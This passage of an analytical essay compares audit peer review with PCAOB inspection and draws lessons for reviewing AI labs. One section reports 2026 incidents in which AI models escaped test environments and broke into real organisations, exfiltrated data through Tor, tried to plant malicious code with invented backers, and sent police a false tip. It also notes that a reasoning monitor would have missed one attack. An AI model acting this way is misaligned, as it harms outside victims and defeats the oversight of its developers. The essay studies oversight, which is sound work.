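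The gap in the average number of weaknesses is wider. Lennox and Pittman acknowledge that the inspectors may have been tougher, but they warn against comparing the numbers because the two kinds of report record different things. PCAOB inspectors list each serious fault in each audit they sample, while peer reviewers listed problems that recurred across a firm's work. If a firm skipped the same test in three audits, inspectors could record three faults and peer reviewers one. But peer reviewers had a lower bar than the PCAOB for listing a weakness, which only had to leave slightly more than a remote possibility of substandard work.

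The counts also rise with the reviewer's effort. PCAOB inspectors spent a median of four days at firms with fewer than 100 public clients and five months at larger firms. Their reports listed an average of 0.5 weaknesses at firms with one public client and 10.5 at firms with at least 100, although earlier research had found that larger firms do better audits. The counts also depend on how strict the inspectors are, so a fall in findings, like the PCAOB's in 2026, could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors.

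Calculating a detection rate requires an estimate of how many faults the work contained. That estimate usually comes from having a second, preferably better, reviewer examine the same work.

### The audits nobody opens

A reviewer can miss a fault by never opening the audit that contains it. PCAOB-inspected firms with 11 to 99 public clients had 27 on average, according to Lennox and Pittman, and the inspectors examined about six of those audits. Suppose that three of the 27 are faulty and that the inspectors choose six at random. They will meet no faulty audit if all three are among the 21 they leave alone. The probability of that is:

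21/27 × 20/26 × 19/25 ≈ 0.45

Inspectors therefore have about a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one faulty audit. Even if they never overlooked a fault, they would give this firm a clean report almost half the time.

Real inspectors also miss faults in the audits they open. If they recognised 60 percent of the faulty audits they opened, the chance of reporting at least one would drop to about 36 percent. On average, they would open 22 percent of the firm's faulty audits and recognise 60 percent of those, so they would report only 13 percent.

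More frequent visits make finding a fault much more likely. If perfect inspectors drew a new random sample of six audits every year, and three of the 27 audits were faulty each time, they would have about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one faulty audit within three years. Yearly visits alone could therefore help the PCAOB find more faults at the largest audit firms than peer reviews held every three years did, even if its inspectors were no more skilled or independent than the peer reviewers.

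Both systems chose riskier audits to review, which also raises the chance of finding faults if the reviewers judge the risk correctly. Peer review let firms withhold audits, which can lower that chance.

### Second looks at peer-reviewed audits

In 2014, the AICPA began having experts re-examine peer-reviewed work. Surgent, a company that trains accountants, reports that 43 percent of the engagements examined that year failed to meet professional standards, and that peer reviewers had done a poor job of spotting those failures.

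These re-reviews take place after the peer reviewer has submitted the report. The AICPA picks one audit that the peer reviewer examined and gives the accounts and working papers to an expert in that kind of audit. The peer reviewer learns of the check only at that point. Most of the chosen audits cover employee benefit plans or organisations that spend public money. An audit counts as faulty if it departs from professional standards in a way that would matter to a reasonable reader of the accounts.

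The AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025) gives the results. Some audits were chosen at random and others for risk, so the last column of the table covers only the random sample. The AICPA suspended the programme in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2024 figures are incomplete.

| Year | Audits re-examined | Faulty, according to the expert | Caught by the peer reviewer | Share caught, random sample only |
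|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 190 | 104 | 42 (40%) | 55% |
| 2016 | 108 | 38 | 18 (47%) | 50% |
| 2017 | 87 | 43 | 27 (63%) | 62% |
| 2018 | 185 | 108 | 68 (63%) | 70% |
| 2019 | 79 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 80% |
| 2021 | 34 | 14 | 7 (50%) | No random sample |
| 2022 | 105 | 45 | 28 (62%) | 72% |
| 2023 | 67 | 23 | 12 (52%) | 52% |
| 2024 | 75 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 63% |

Over the whole period, the experts judged 441 audits faulty. Peer reviewers had caught 251 of them, or 57 percent. In the random samples alone, peer reviewers caught 65 percent.

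The AICPA credits its oversight and training with improving reviewers' performance. The share of faulty audits that reviewers caught rose from 40 percent in 2015 to 80 percent in 2019, but this exaggerates the improvement because the 2015 figure includes many audits chosen for risk and the 2019 figure almost none. The random samples still show a rise from 55 to 80 percent, followed by a fall to 52 percent in 2023. There were only 23 faulty audits that year, and catching three more would have raised the rate by 13 points, so it is hard to say whether reviewers got worse.

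The experts probably missed some faults too, so the true detection rate is probably lower. Peer reviews of public company auditors ended after 2002, and these figures come from a later period and mostly from other kinds of audit. They are still the best direct evidence of how often peer reviewers miss serious faults in the files they examine.

Lack of independence from the profession cannot fully explain these misses, because the experts were accountants too, and some came from firms that do many such audits. But the experts knew the specialty well, and the AICPA approved them, whereas a firm can usually choose its own peer reviewer. The results do not separate the effects of these two differences. When a reviewer misses a faulty audit, however, the AICPA's feedback does distinguish reviewers who knew enough to find the fault from those who did not.

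### The Labor Department's studies

The US Labor Department oversees private benefit plans. Its staff examined random samples of plan audits, whether or not a peer reviewer had seen them, and then looked up each audit firm's peer review grade. The department's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) covered 400 audits and estimated that 39 percent of all plan audits had major faults. The department's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) covered 307 audits and put the figure at 30 percent.

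Firms with the top peer review grade, now called "Pass", carried out 96 of the 105 faulty audits (91 percent) in the 2023 study and 194 of 234 (83 percent) in the earlier one. The department concluded that peer review does not help identify faulty plan audits. The AICPA replied that the grade covers a firm's whole practice, so one bad audit in a minor line of business may not justify a lower grade.

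The AICPA's reply is fair but incomplete. The 91 percent is not a miss rate, because the peer reviewer may never have opened the faulty audit, and almost every firm in the study had a Pass anyway. Comparing firms with different grades is more useful. In the 2023 sample, 33 percent of the audits by Pass firms were faulty, compared with 34 percent of the whole sample, so a client learned almost nothing from knowing that a firm had passed. Firms graded "Pass with deficiencies" carried out only ten of the audits, but seven were faulty, so a poor grade did seem to be a useful warning.

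The department's results also provide a rough check on the AICPA's detection rate. Peer reviewers judged about 22 percent of the plan audits they examined from 2022 to 2024 to be faulty. They must examine at least one plan audit at every firm that does any, so their sample contains many small practices. The department found the worst work at such practices, rating 70 percent of audits faulty at firms with one or two plan audits a year, compared with 17 percent at firms with 100 or more. If each firm counts equally, the department's rates imply that roughly half of the audits peer reviewers examined were faulty. By that estimate, peer reviewers identified less than half of the faulty audits. This calculation is cruder than the AICPA's direct comparison because the department and the peer reviewers examined different years and may have applied different standards.

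Nobody appears to have published a re-examination of audits that PCAOB inspectors had already checked, so nobody outside the PCAOB can estimate what share of errors the inspectors find. They do find some. Lennox and Pittman cite a study by Hermanson and colleagues of 316 early inspection reports on small firms, and in 22 of these the inspection had led a client to correct its published accounts. But we don't know how many similar errors the inspectors missed, so we can't say whether inspection or peer review finds the larger share.

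### Whether the verdicts track real quality

Researchers have also compared the reviewers' verdicts with other signs of good or bad auditing. Gunny and Zhang, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, used four such signs:

- unusual accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers can use to move profit between periods
- later corrections of a client's accounts
- profits that only just met analysts' forecasts
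- the auditor's readiness to warn that a client might not survive.

They found that PCAOB reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but found no evidence that peer review opinions did.

The result for peer review is weaker than it sounds, because reviewers gave so few bad grades. Only 64 of the 1,982 reports that Lennox and Pittman collected were modified or adverse, so a study could easily miss a real difference. The PCAOB's success could be partly circular, because inspections sometimes cause a client to correct its accounts, and the correction then counts as a sign of poor auditing.

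Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) reached a more favourable conclusion about peer review, using claims data from a company that insures audit firms against lawsuits. According to Lennox and Pittman's summary, firms that received unfavourable peer review opinions were more likely to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. An insurer can learn about such practices even when nothing looks wrong in the clients' published accounts.

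Both findings can be true. Overwork and careless acceptance of clients are failures of a firm's quality control system, which peer reviewers graded. The PCAOB's published findings concern individual audits, so they are more likely to match signs of trouble in individual companies' accounts. A reviewer's verdict may be informative about little beyond the part of the firm that the reviewer examined.

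PCAOB inspectors also found more weaknesses at firms with unfavourable peer reviews, even after Lennox and Pittman allowed for firm size. The PCAOB seems to have taken those reviews seriously. Of the previously reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12.2 percent had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 2.9 percent in 2005 and none in the next two years. However, inspectors who knew about a bad review may have searched harder, so the two systems' findings are not fully independent.

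On balance, a bad peer review grade was worth taking seriously. But peer reviewers gave bad grades so rarely that most firms that did poor work probably had good grades.

### Doubts about the inspectors' expertise

A reviewer has to be both able and willing to report a fault. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose was one of the scholars who saw the 2002 reform as trading expertise for independence. In a passage quoted by Lennox and Pittman, she argued that a reviewer's work requires "broad and deep, current expertise" in matters such as audit methods and clients' industries, which practising partners had. Auditors were rather sceptical of both systems, according to Löhlein.

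Auditors' complaint about inspectors' competence is plausible, although auditors have an interest in doubting their critics. Accounting rules and clients' businesses change, and an inspector who left practice years ago may not recognise a new kind of mistake.

The re-reviews suggest that being a practising auditor is not enough either, since peer reviewers who were active in the profession missed about two in five faulty audits. The Labor Department found far fewer faults at firms that did many plan audits, and its 2015 study linked specialised training to better work. Experience with the kind of audit under review seems to matter more than whether the reviewer still works at an audit firm. An inspectorate could hire such specialists, but until someone re-examines the PCAOB's work, we cannot tell how well its inspectors make up for no longer practising.

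### Who noticed the AI failures of 2026

In a series of incidents in 2026, AI models did things to real people or organisations during what were supposed to be tests. No rival lab or government inspector was reviewing the labs' safety practices at the time, so the incidents cannot show which would do better. They do offer some evidence on how labs' failures come to light, including who noticed them and how late.

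On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and that OpenAI says it noticed too.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic could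 reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic staff found a set of test runs that the company's first search had missed. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and the company found no other case as serious.

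The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a failure. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert. It had not built any real-time monitoring for the test, and is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

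On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts or enter personal data but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

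| What happened in 2026 | Who noticed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Seven months |
| From April: three Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months |
| 18 July: Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | Anthropic | Two months, including the time taken to report it |
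| 25–28 July: agents in AISI's test targeted real people and organisations | AISI's security staff and a software maintainer | Up to three days |

AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic did, but that is weak evidence that governments are more vigilant. The Tor traffic was conspicuous, and AISI found it through general security monitoring. The agency had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. A government body that tests dangerous models needs outside checks too.

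The longest delays involved records that nobody had a particular reason to open. Outside pressure helped in two cases. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start looking, and the preparation for METR's investigation exposed the January break-in before METR examined anything.

Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers, argue that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. The argument is strong for Anthropic's cases, because the victims it reached knew nothing of the break-ins, but less convincing for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and could have made it public.

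Anthropic at first misjudged the records even when it had the right ones. In July it described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Staff later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 attack with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model often continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

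Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted that reasoning. A human reviewer who relied on a lab's own explanation of an incident could make a similar mistake.

### How to measure detection at AI labs

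No second-look data appear to exist for reviews of AI labs, including the 2025 exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the Anthropic break-ins, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and permission to hear confidential information from employees. It may well correct Anthropic's account, but it knows which incidents it is investigating, so its work will not show how often a reviewer would have found them unaided.

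One option is to copy the AICPA by having a second team examine a random sample of the material a first team reviewed at a lab, without knowing the first team's conclusions. This would work well for safety tests, incident reports and release decisions, where faults are probably common enough to appear in a modest sample.

Rare incidents are harder to rule out by sampling. Anthropic's filter set aside about 472 million records without a closer look. Suppose that people read 300,000 of these at random and found no serious incident. They could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 100,000, so the rest could still contain more than 4,000 incidents. Automated searches can cover far more records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such search of recent internal tests, which found several badly configured environments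 but no further break-ins. Somebody would still have to measure how many incidents the automated search misses.

Planted faults would solve this problem, because the organisers would know how many there were. An outside body could add a fake incident to a set of records, leave a test environment open to a harmless imitation of the internet, or supply a model trained to hide a dangerous ability. It would then count how many faults the reviewers found. Anthropic has tried something similar on a very small scale by running its new safeguards on the known break-ins. The filters that block hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three of the main incidents, and the checks on autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. But the company already knew about these attacks when it chose what to test, so the result probably overstates how well the safeguards work.

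Three faults are far too few for a useful comparison between two kinds of reviewer. The organisers would need to give each reviewer about 80 planted faults to distinguish reliably between one who finds 60 percent of faults and one who finds 80 percent. The faults would also need to be realistic, since a reviewer who finds crude ones may still miss a subtle one.

Researchers can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any, by having two teams review the same material separately. Ecologists use this method to count wild animals. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists, the first team has found two-thirds of the second team's faults. Assuming that it found two-thirds of all the faults, there were about 30 in total, and both teams missed five. The estimate of missed faults will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things,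 so they should have different backgrounds. A team of engineers from a rival lab and a team of government inspectors would suit, and their lists would also show which team had found more.

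## Who controls the reviewer

A reviewer who finds a serious fault still has to be willing to report it. Under peer review, audit firms chose and paid their own reviewers, so a reviewer who gave a bad grade risked losing the firm's business. PCAOB inspectors do not depend on audit firms for fees, but some hope to work for those firms later, and the SEC can replace the board they answer to.

### Choosing a friendly reviewer

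Most audit firms that received a bad peer review hired a different reviewer for the next one. Lennox and Pittman studied 907 firms that had two reviews in a row. Of the 26 that had received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 changed reviewers (69 percent), compared with 283 of the other 881 (32 percent).

It is less clear that changing reviewers helped. Lennox and Pittman estimated that the firms would have received worse opinions if they had made the opposite choice, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, which is weak evidence. Some firms may also have had innocent reasons to switch, such as a quarrel or the hope of more useful advice.

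Still, the 26 cases may understate the problem. A reviewer who expected to lose a client after a bad grade could give a good one, and the firm would then have no reason to switch.

Firms could also leave peer review. Once PCAOB inspections began in 2004, firms needed peer review only to keep their AICPA membership, and those with the worst grades were more likely to stop having reviews. If a firm that left had public company clients, the PCAOB still inspected it, but looked only at its audits of those clients.

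*Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) compares each firm's peer review with its later PCAOB report. The peer review tended to be more favourable than the PCAOB report when the firm had chosen its own reviewer, or when the reviewer probably knew the firm from earlier dealings. The PCAOB reports are an imperfect measure, because firms inspected later tended to do better with the PCAOB than they had with their peers, either because the firms had improved or because the inspectors had become more lenient.

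An earlier study, Wallace (1991), found no sign of bias. According to Löhlein, it compared reviews by AICPA-appointed teams, associations of audit firms and single firms, and the type of reviewer made no significant difference to the outcome. Wallace concluded that the results were valid.

The later evidence contradicts Wallace less than it seems to. Hilary and Lennox examined 1,001 reviews in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005). Single firms carried out 914 of them, associations 73 and AICPA-appointed teams 14. The AICPA's teams gave harsher opinions, even after allowing for the size of the reviewed firm and any lawsuits against it, but 14 reviews is a small sample to generalize from. Hilary and Lennox found no reliable difference between associations and single firms. Wallace's categories may have been too broad to reveal the problem, since reviews by friendly firms and by rivals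 both counted as single-firm reviews.

### Rivals were harsher

Hilary and Lennox also checked whether the reviewing firm competed with the firm it reviewed. They treated two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were close together. Across 880 reviews by single firms, competitors gave less favorable opinions. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large when "close" meant within 50 miles as when it meant within 150 miles.

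A rival reviewing a firm might exaggerate its faults to win clients. But reviewed firms could object in a letter to the AICPA, and Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found none that disputed the review. This suggests the faults were real, although a firm might have kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to a bad report.

Another possibility is that nearby firms knew more. Anantharaman found that reviewers from the same area tended to give more negative opinions than the PCAOB later did, and that reviewers with relevant industry knowledge were less likely to give unusually favourable ones. Further analysis suggested that both groups had more expertise about the particular firm under review. A local competitor may know which clients a firm has accepted after others turned them away, and which of its partners are overworked.

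These results support Thomas's claim that members of an industry body would want their rivals scrutinised. They are also the best evidence from accounting for lab-to-lab review, since competitors were stricter reviewers even in a profession that critics called too incestuous. But an accounting firm that wanted an easy review could avoid its competitors by choosing a reviewer from another city, an option that a lab surrounded by direct rivals would not have.

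Hilary and Lennox also found that firms that reviewed others were less likely to receive unfavourable opinions themselves. This may only mean that better firms became reviewers, since a reviewing firm normally needed a clean report of its own, but it could also reflect professional courtesy. Hilary and Lennox found no violations of the AICPA's ban on reciprocal reviews. However, the ban would not by itself have stopped three firms from reviewing one another in a circle, and such circles would be hard to avoid among a dozen labs.

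### Preparing the files

A firm could also influence what the reviewer saw. *Peer review effectiveness* (Russell and Armitage, 2006) drew on 200 replies to a questionnaire sent to 500 randomly chosen American audit firms. Almost half of the firms that replied had worked on the selected files before handing them over, according to Löhlein's summary. A fifth could choose which audit the reviewer examined, and most of these picked one unlikely to attract criticism.

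Some of this did not harm the underlying audit. A firm might, for example, put papers in order or add a missing signature. But 9 percent of the firms, or about 18, admitted duplicating working papers and may not have done the work the papers described. Another 1 percent had neglected professional standards because they thought a reviewer was unlikely to select the audit.

Russell and Armitage acknowledge that most of the loopholes they asked about were not widely used. They also warn that firms may have feared the consequences of answering truthfully, so the real figures could be higher. The 300 firms that did not reply might have had more to hide, or they might have been too busy to respond.

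PCAOB inspection closes some of these loopholes, because the firm cannot choose which audits are inspected. But Hilary and Lennox note that firms know in advance when inspectors are coming, so they can still tidy their paperwork. Reviewers who rely on documents can always be misled to some extent by firms that are better at documentation than at auditing. An AI lab could similarly write a convincing risk assessment after deciding to release a model.

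### The review that the profession would not pay for

The Public Oversight Board, which supervised peer review, was formally independent. It set its own budget and appointed its own members and staff. But its money came from the audit firms' dues, which allowed the firms to block an investigation in 2000.

The dispute began after investigators found thousands of violations of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Employees or their relatives owned investments in half of the firm's audit clients, according to the magazine CFO. In December 1999 the SEC asked the board to check whether other firms were obeying the same rules, and the board planned special reviews of the eight largest. Some firms resisted, and KPMG's chairman, Stephen Butler, told CFO that there was "absolutely no value" in going back over years of investments.

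On 3 May 2000, Brumbeloe (2000), director of the AICPA's SEC Practice Section, wrote to the board that the section would not pay any invoice for the special reviews until everyone involved had agreed to the reviews and approved the work plan. The SEC's chairman called this "a significant setback to self-regulation". In a letter that September, the SEC (2000) described it as several firms and the AICPA "cutting off funding". Brumbeloe told *CFO* that the aim was only to suspend work until the parties settled its scope.

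Even on Brumbeloe's account, the firms under investigation had a veto over the investigation. The SEC negotiated a more limited set of reviews, and the firms agreed to them. But the Public Oversight Board reported that there was almost no progress over the next 21 months and that it was never able to carry out the reviews.

The profession achieved this by refusing to pay only for the one inquiry that threatened its largest members, while it continued to pay for the board's routine work. In its final report, the board recommended that its successor's funding be "beyond the reach of the profession", and Congress followed that principle when it funded the PCAOB through a levy on public companies.

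### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Despite the levy, an audit firm corrupted PCAOB inspections in another way. From 2015 to 2017, senior people in KPMG's national office, which was responsible for the firm's quality control system, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to an SEC order, they also learned how the inspectors selected audits and which parts of each audit they would focus on. KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections and wanted better results.

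The information came from PCAOB staff. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that two PCAOB officials had left to work at KPMG and that a third leaked plans while seeking a job there. One of the two who moved had led inspections. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that prosecutors claimed she passed on information while still at the PCAOB and got more from a former colleague after joining KPMG.

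KPMG's partners used the lists to go back over the chosen audits and revise the working papers before the inspectors arrived. If the scheme had remained secret, a fall in KPMG's Part I.A findings would have looked like an improvement in its audits.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined the former head of KPMG's audit practice $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The fine was the largest the PCAOB had imposed on an individual in a settled case.

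The criminal cases went less well for the government. Courts convicted six people of federal fraud charges, and some received prison sentences. But Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* reports that in August 2023 prosecutors asked to drop the charges against two of them. Recent court rulings had convinced prosecutors that the PCAOB's plans were not the kind of property that the wire fraud law protects. The other four convictions were also thrown out.

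An AI inspectorate would have similar secrets to protect, such as the hidden tests that Hassabis proposes. A lab that obtained the test questions could train its model on them, which would be easier than rewriting a year of audit papers and harder to detect. Given the KPMG case, Congress would be wise to make leaking or buying such tests a specific crime instead of relying on general fraud laws.

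### Moving between inspector and firm

People move in both directions between the PCAOB and the firms it inspects. The PCAOB needs experienced auditors, and most of them have worked at an audit firm. The firms value people who know what inspectors look for. A former inspector can use that knowledge honestly by teaching auditors to avoid common mistakes.

An inspector may go easy on a firm that could later hire them. The third official in the KPMG case is an extreme example, because the leak and the job application happened together. The case does not show how often the prospect of a job affects ordinary inspections, where the inspector may only have to decide whether a doubtful point deserves a comment form. That prospect may even make some ambitious inspectors stricter, because a firm looking to improve its audits would want someone who finds faults.

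The same problem can occur among senior regulators. The PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work at Ernst & Young, and the SEC's chief accountant is a former partner there. A career at a large audit firm is a normal qualification for these jobs. But the three have influence over Ernst & Young's inspection reports, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said publicly whether these officials recused themselves from decisions about the firm.

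### The PCAOB since 2025

The biggest recent threat to the PCAOB's independence has come from the government. Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for a new administration, recommended abolishing the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have done so, but the Senate removed the provision.

The SEC then used its own powers over the PCAOB to replace all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and require a substantial reduction in staff. George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, describes these changes in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering further deep cuts.

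On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published reports on its 2025 inspections of the largest firms. Kramer looked at the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). The share of their inspected audits with a Part I.A finding was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and 5 percent in 2025. KPMG had the highest rate of the four in 2025, at 13 percent, which was lower than any of the four firms' rates in 2024.

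A simple test shows whether luck could explain the latest fall. The PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each firm, or about 256 a year. If the true rate had been the same in both years, the best estimate of it would be the average of 20 and 8 percent, or 14 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such samples normally varies by chance, would be:

√(0.14 × 0.86 × 2/256) ≈ 0.031

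The observed gap was 0.12. Dividing it by the standard error gives the test statistic, z:

z = 0.12 / 0.031 ≈ 3.9

A gap this wide would occur by chance about once in 11,000 times. Kramer, who did the calculation with the AI model Claude, puts it at one in 14,000. He also gives odds of one in 6,000 for Ernst & Young alone, but that figure is a little misleading because he singled out the firm with the largest fall. If we allow for the choice among four firms, the odds are closer to one in 1,500, which is still very unlikely.

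The test rules out only luck, because z would be the same whether auditors had done better work, inspectors had become more lenient, or the PCAOB had chosen easier audits to inspect. It also treats the inspected audits as random samples, although the PCAOB chooses most of them based on risk.

Kramer's suspicion depends partly on the fall having accelerated. He calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of 17 percent in 2025, and the trend since 2023 a rate of 14 percent. But those forecasts also rest on samples. If the PCAOB inspected about 256 audits in each earlier year, the margin of error is about 8 points either way for the 17 percent forecast and about 11 points for the 14 percent forecast. The actual rate of 8 percent is just below the first range and well within the second. The fall is real, but the evidence that it suddenly sped up is weak.

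### Better audits or softer inspectors

The reports' dates also make Kramer suspicious. All four of the previous year's reports carried the same date, but in 2026 the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. A firm can challenge a draft report with the PCAOB's board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Kramer thinks one or more firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings. He thinks a successful appeal to the SEC is less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the SEC's review, and it published none.

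The firms had some encouragement to challenge the PCAOB's findings. In a July 2026 memo, the law firm King & Spalding wrote that there had "never been a better time" to do so successfully. The PCAOB published no explanation of the improvement, although it had issued a staff study with the previous year's results.

None of this proves that anyone softened the reports. Kramer admits that the explanation is speculative. The dates could reflect a legitimate dispute over a few difficult findings, and removing a bad finding is part of the board's job. Logothetis took office in February 2026, after the 2025 inspection year ended, so if the new leadership affected the results, it probably did so while the board was settling the reports, not while inspectors were at the firms.

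Audits may have improved. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, attributes the lower rates to firms' progress in fixing the problems earlier inspections identified. The Big Four have had years of detailed criticism and plenty of money to act on it. Their combined rate had already fallen from 26 to 20 percent in the reports the previous board issued in March 2025, although a drop that small could be due to chance.

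The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, and that the number had also been in single digits in recent years. This supports the claim that the firms' audits are seldom disastrous, but it is little evidence of whether they improved between 2024 and 2025. The Center also warns, fairly, that inspection results may not be comparable from year to year, which weakens its own claim of progress as much as it weakens Kramer's suspicion.

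Löhlein raised a third explanation long before these reports. In LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (2016), he notes that results under both peer review and inspection tended to improve over time. Firms may have learned to produce the working papers that inspectors like without doing better audits, so results could have improved without political interference.

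Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would settle part of the question. If the inspectors' drafts already showed a rate near 8 percent, the board did not remove many findings. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and Kramer thinks Congress could demand them. A blind re-inspection of a sample of audits from both years would also help. Without such checks, the reports are not good evidence either that audits have improved sharply or that the government has captured the PCAOB.

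### Labs that own shares in their rivals

AI labs have financial ties that could make them more lenient towards one another. In March 2025, the New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Microsoft, which develops its own models, announced in October 2025 that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI. The next month, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon, another model developer, is a large investor in Anthropic.

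A Google engineer who found a serious fault at Anthropic would help Google's AI business compete but reduce the value of Google's stake in Anthropic. The accounting studies don't directly show how a reviewer would behave in that position, because the competing firms in them did not own parts of one another. It would be sensible to bar reviewers whose employers own shares in the company under review, but that would exclude Google, Microsoft and Amazon from reviewing Anthropic, leaving OpenAI, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI among the large American developers.

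Some of the remaining pairs would have the opposite problem. Musk has sued OpenAI, so a harsh review of OpenAI by SpaceXAI would persuade few people, even if it were accurate.

### Access as a means of control

An outside evaluator with no financial ties to a lab still depends on the lab for access to its models, records and staff. The lab can give early access to evaluators it likes and make others wait or refuse them. It can also attach conditions to access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they sought control over what evaluators could publish.

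This gives a lab much the same power that audit firms had when they chose their peer reviewers. Its use might be harder to notice, because a lab could let a critical evaluator's agreement expire or offer the next model to someone else, rather than dismiss the evaluator. Having an independent body assign the auditors would help only if the lab also had to give them access.

The Commerce Department's testing center also depends on the labs' consent, and its leaders answer to an administration that has its own relations with the labs. Both the labs and the administration can therefore put pressure on the center.

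### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

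The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could expose a security weakness or a trade secret. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because of what they were discussing.

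The effect on other employees may not depend on the answer. Someone who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, will probably say less. This also weakens the argument that engineers would be more candid with peers or private evaluators than with government inspectors. An employee may fear the lab's managers more than the reviewer, and a private evaluator has no legal power to protect anyone.

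A lab could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before a review, which subjects employees may discuss and with whom. For a compulsory inspection, the law could give employees a right to answer the inspector's questions and forbid the lab from punishing them for it. Employees would still have to protect information the inspector had not asked for, but the lab would no longer decide alone what counted as a breach.

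### Presidential control

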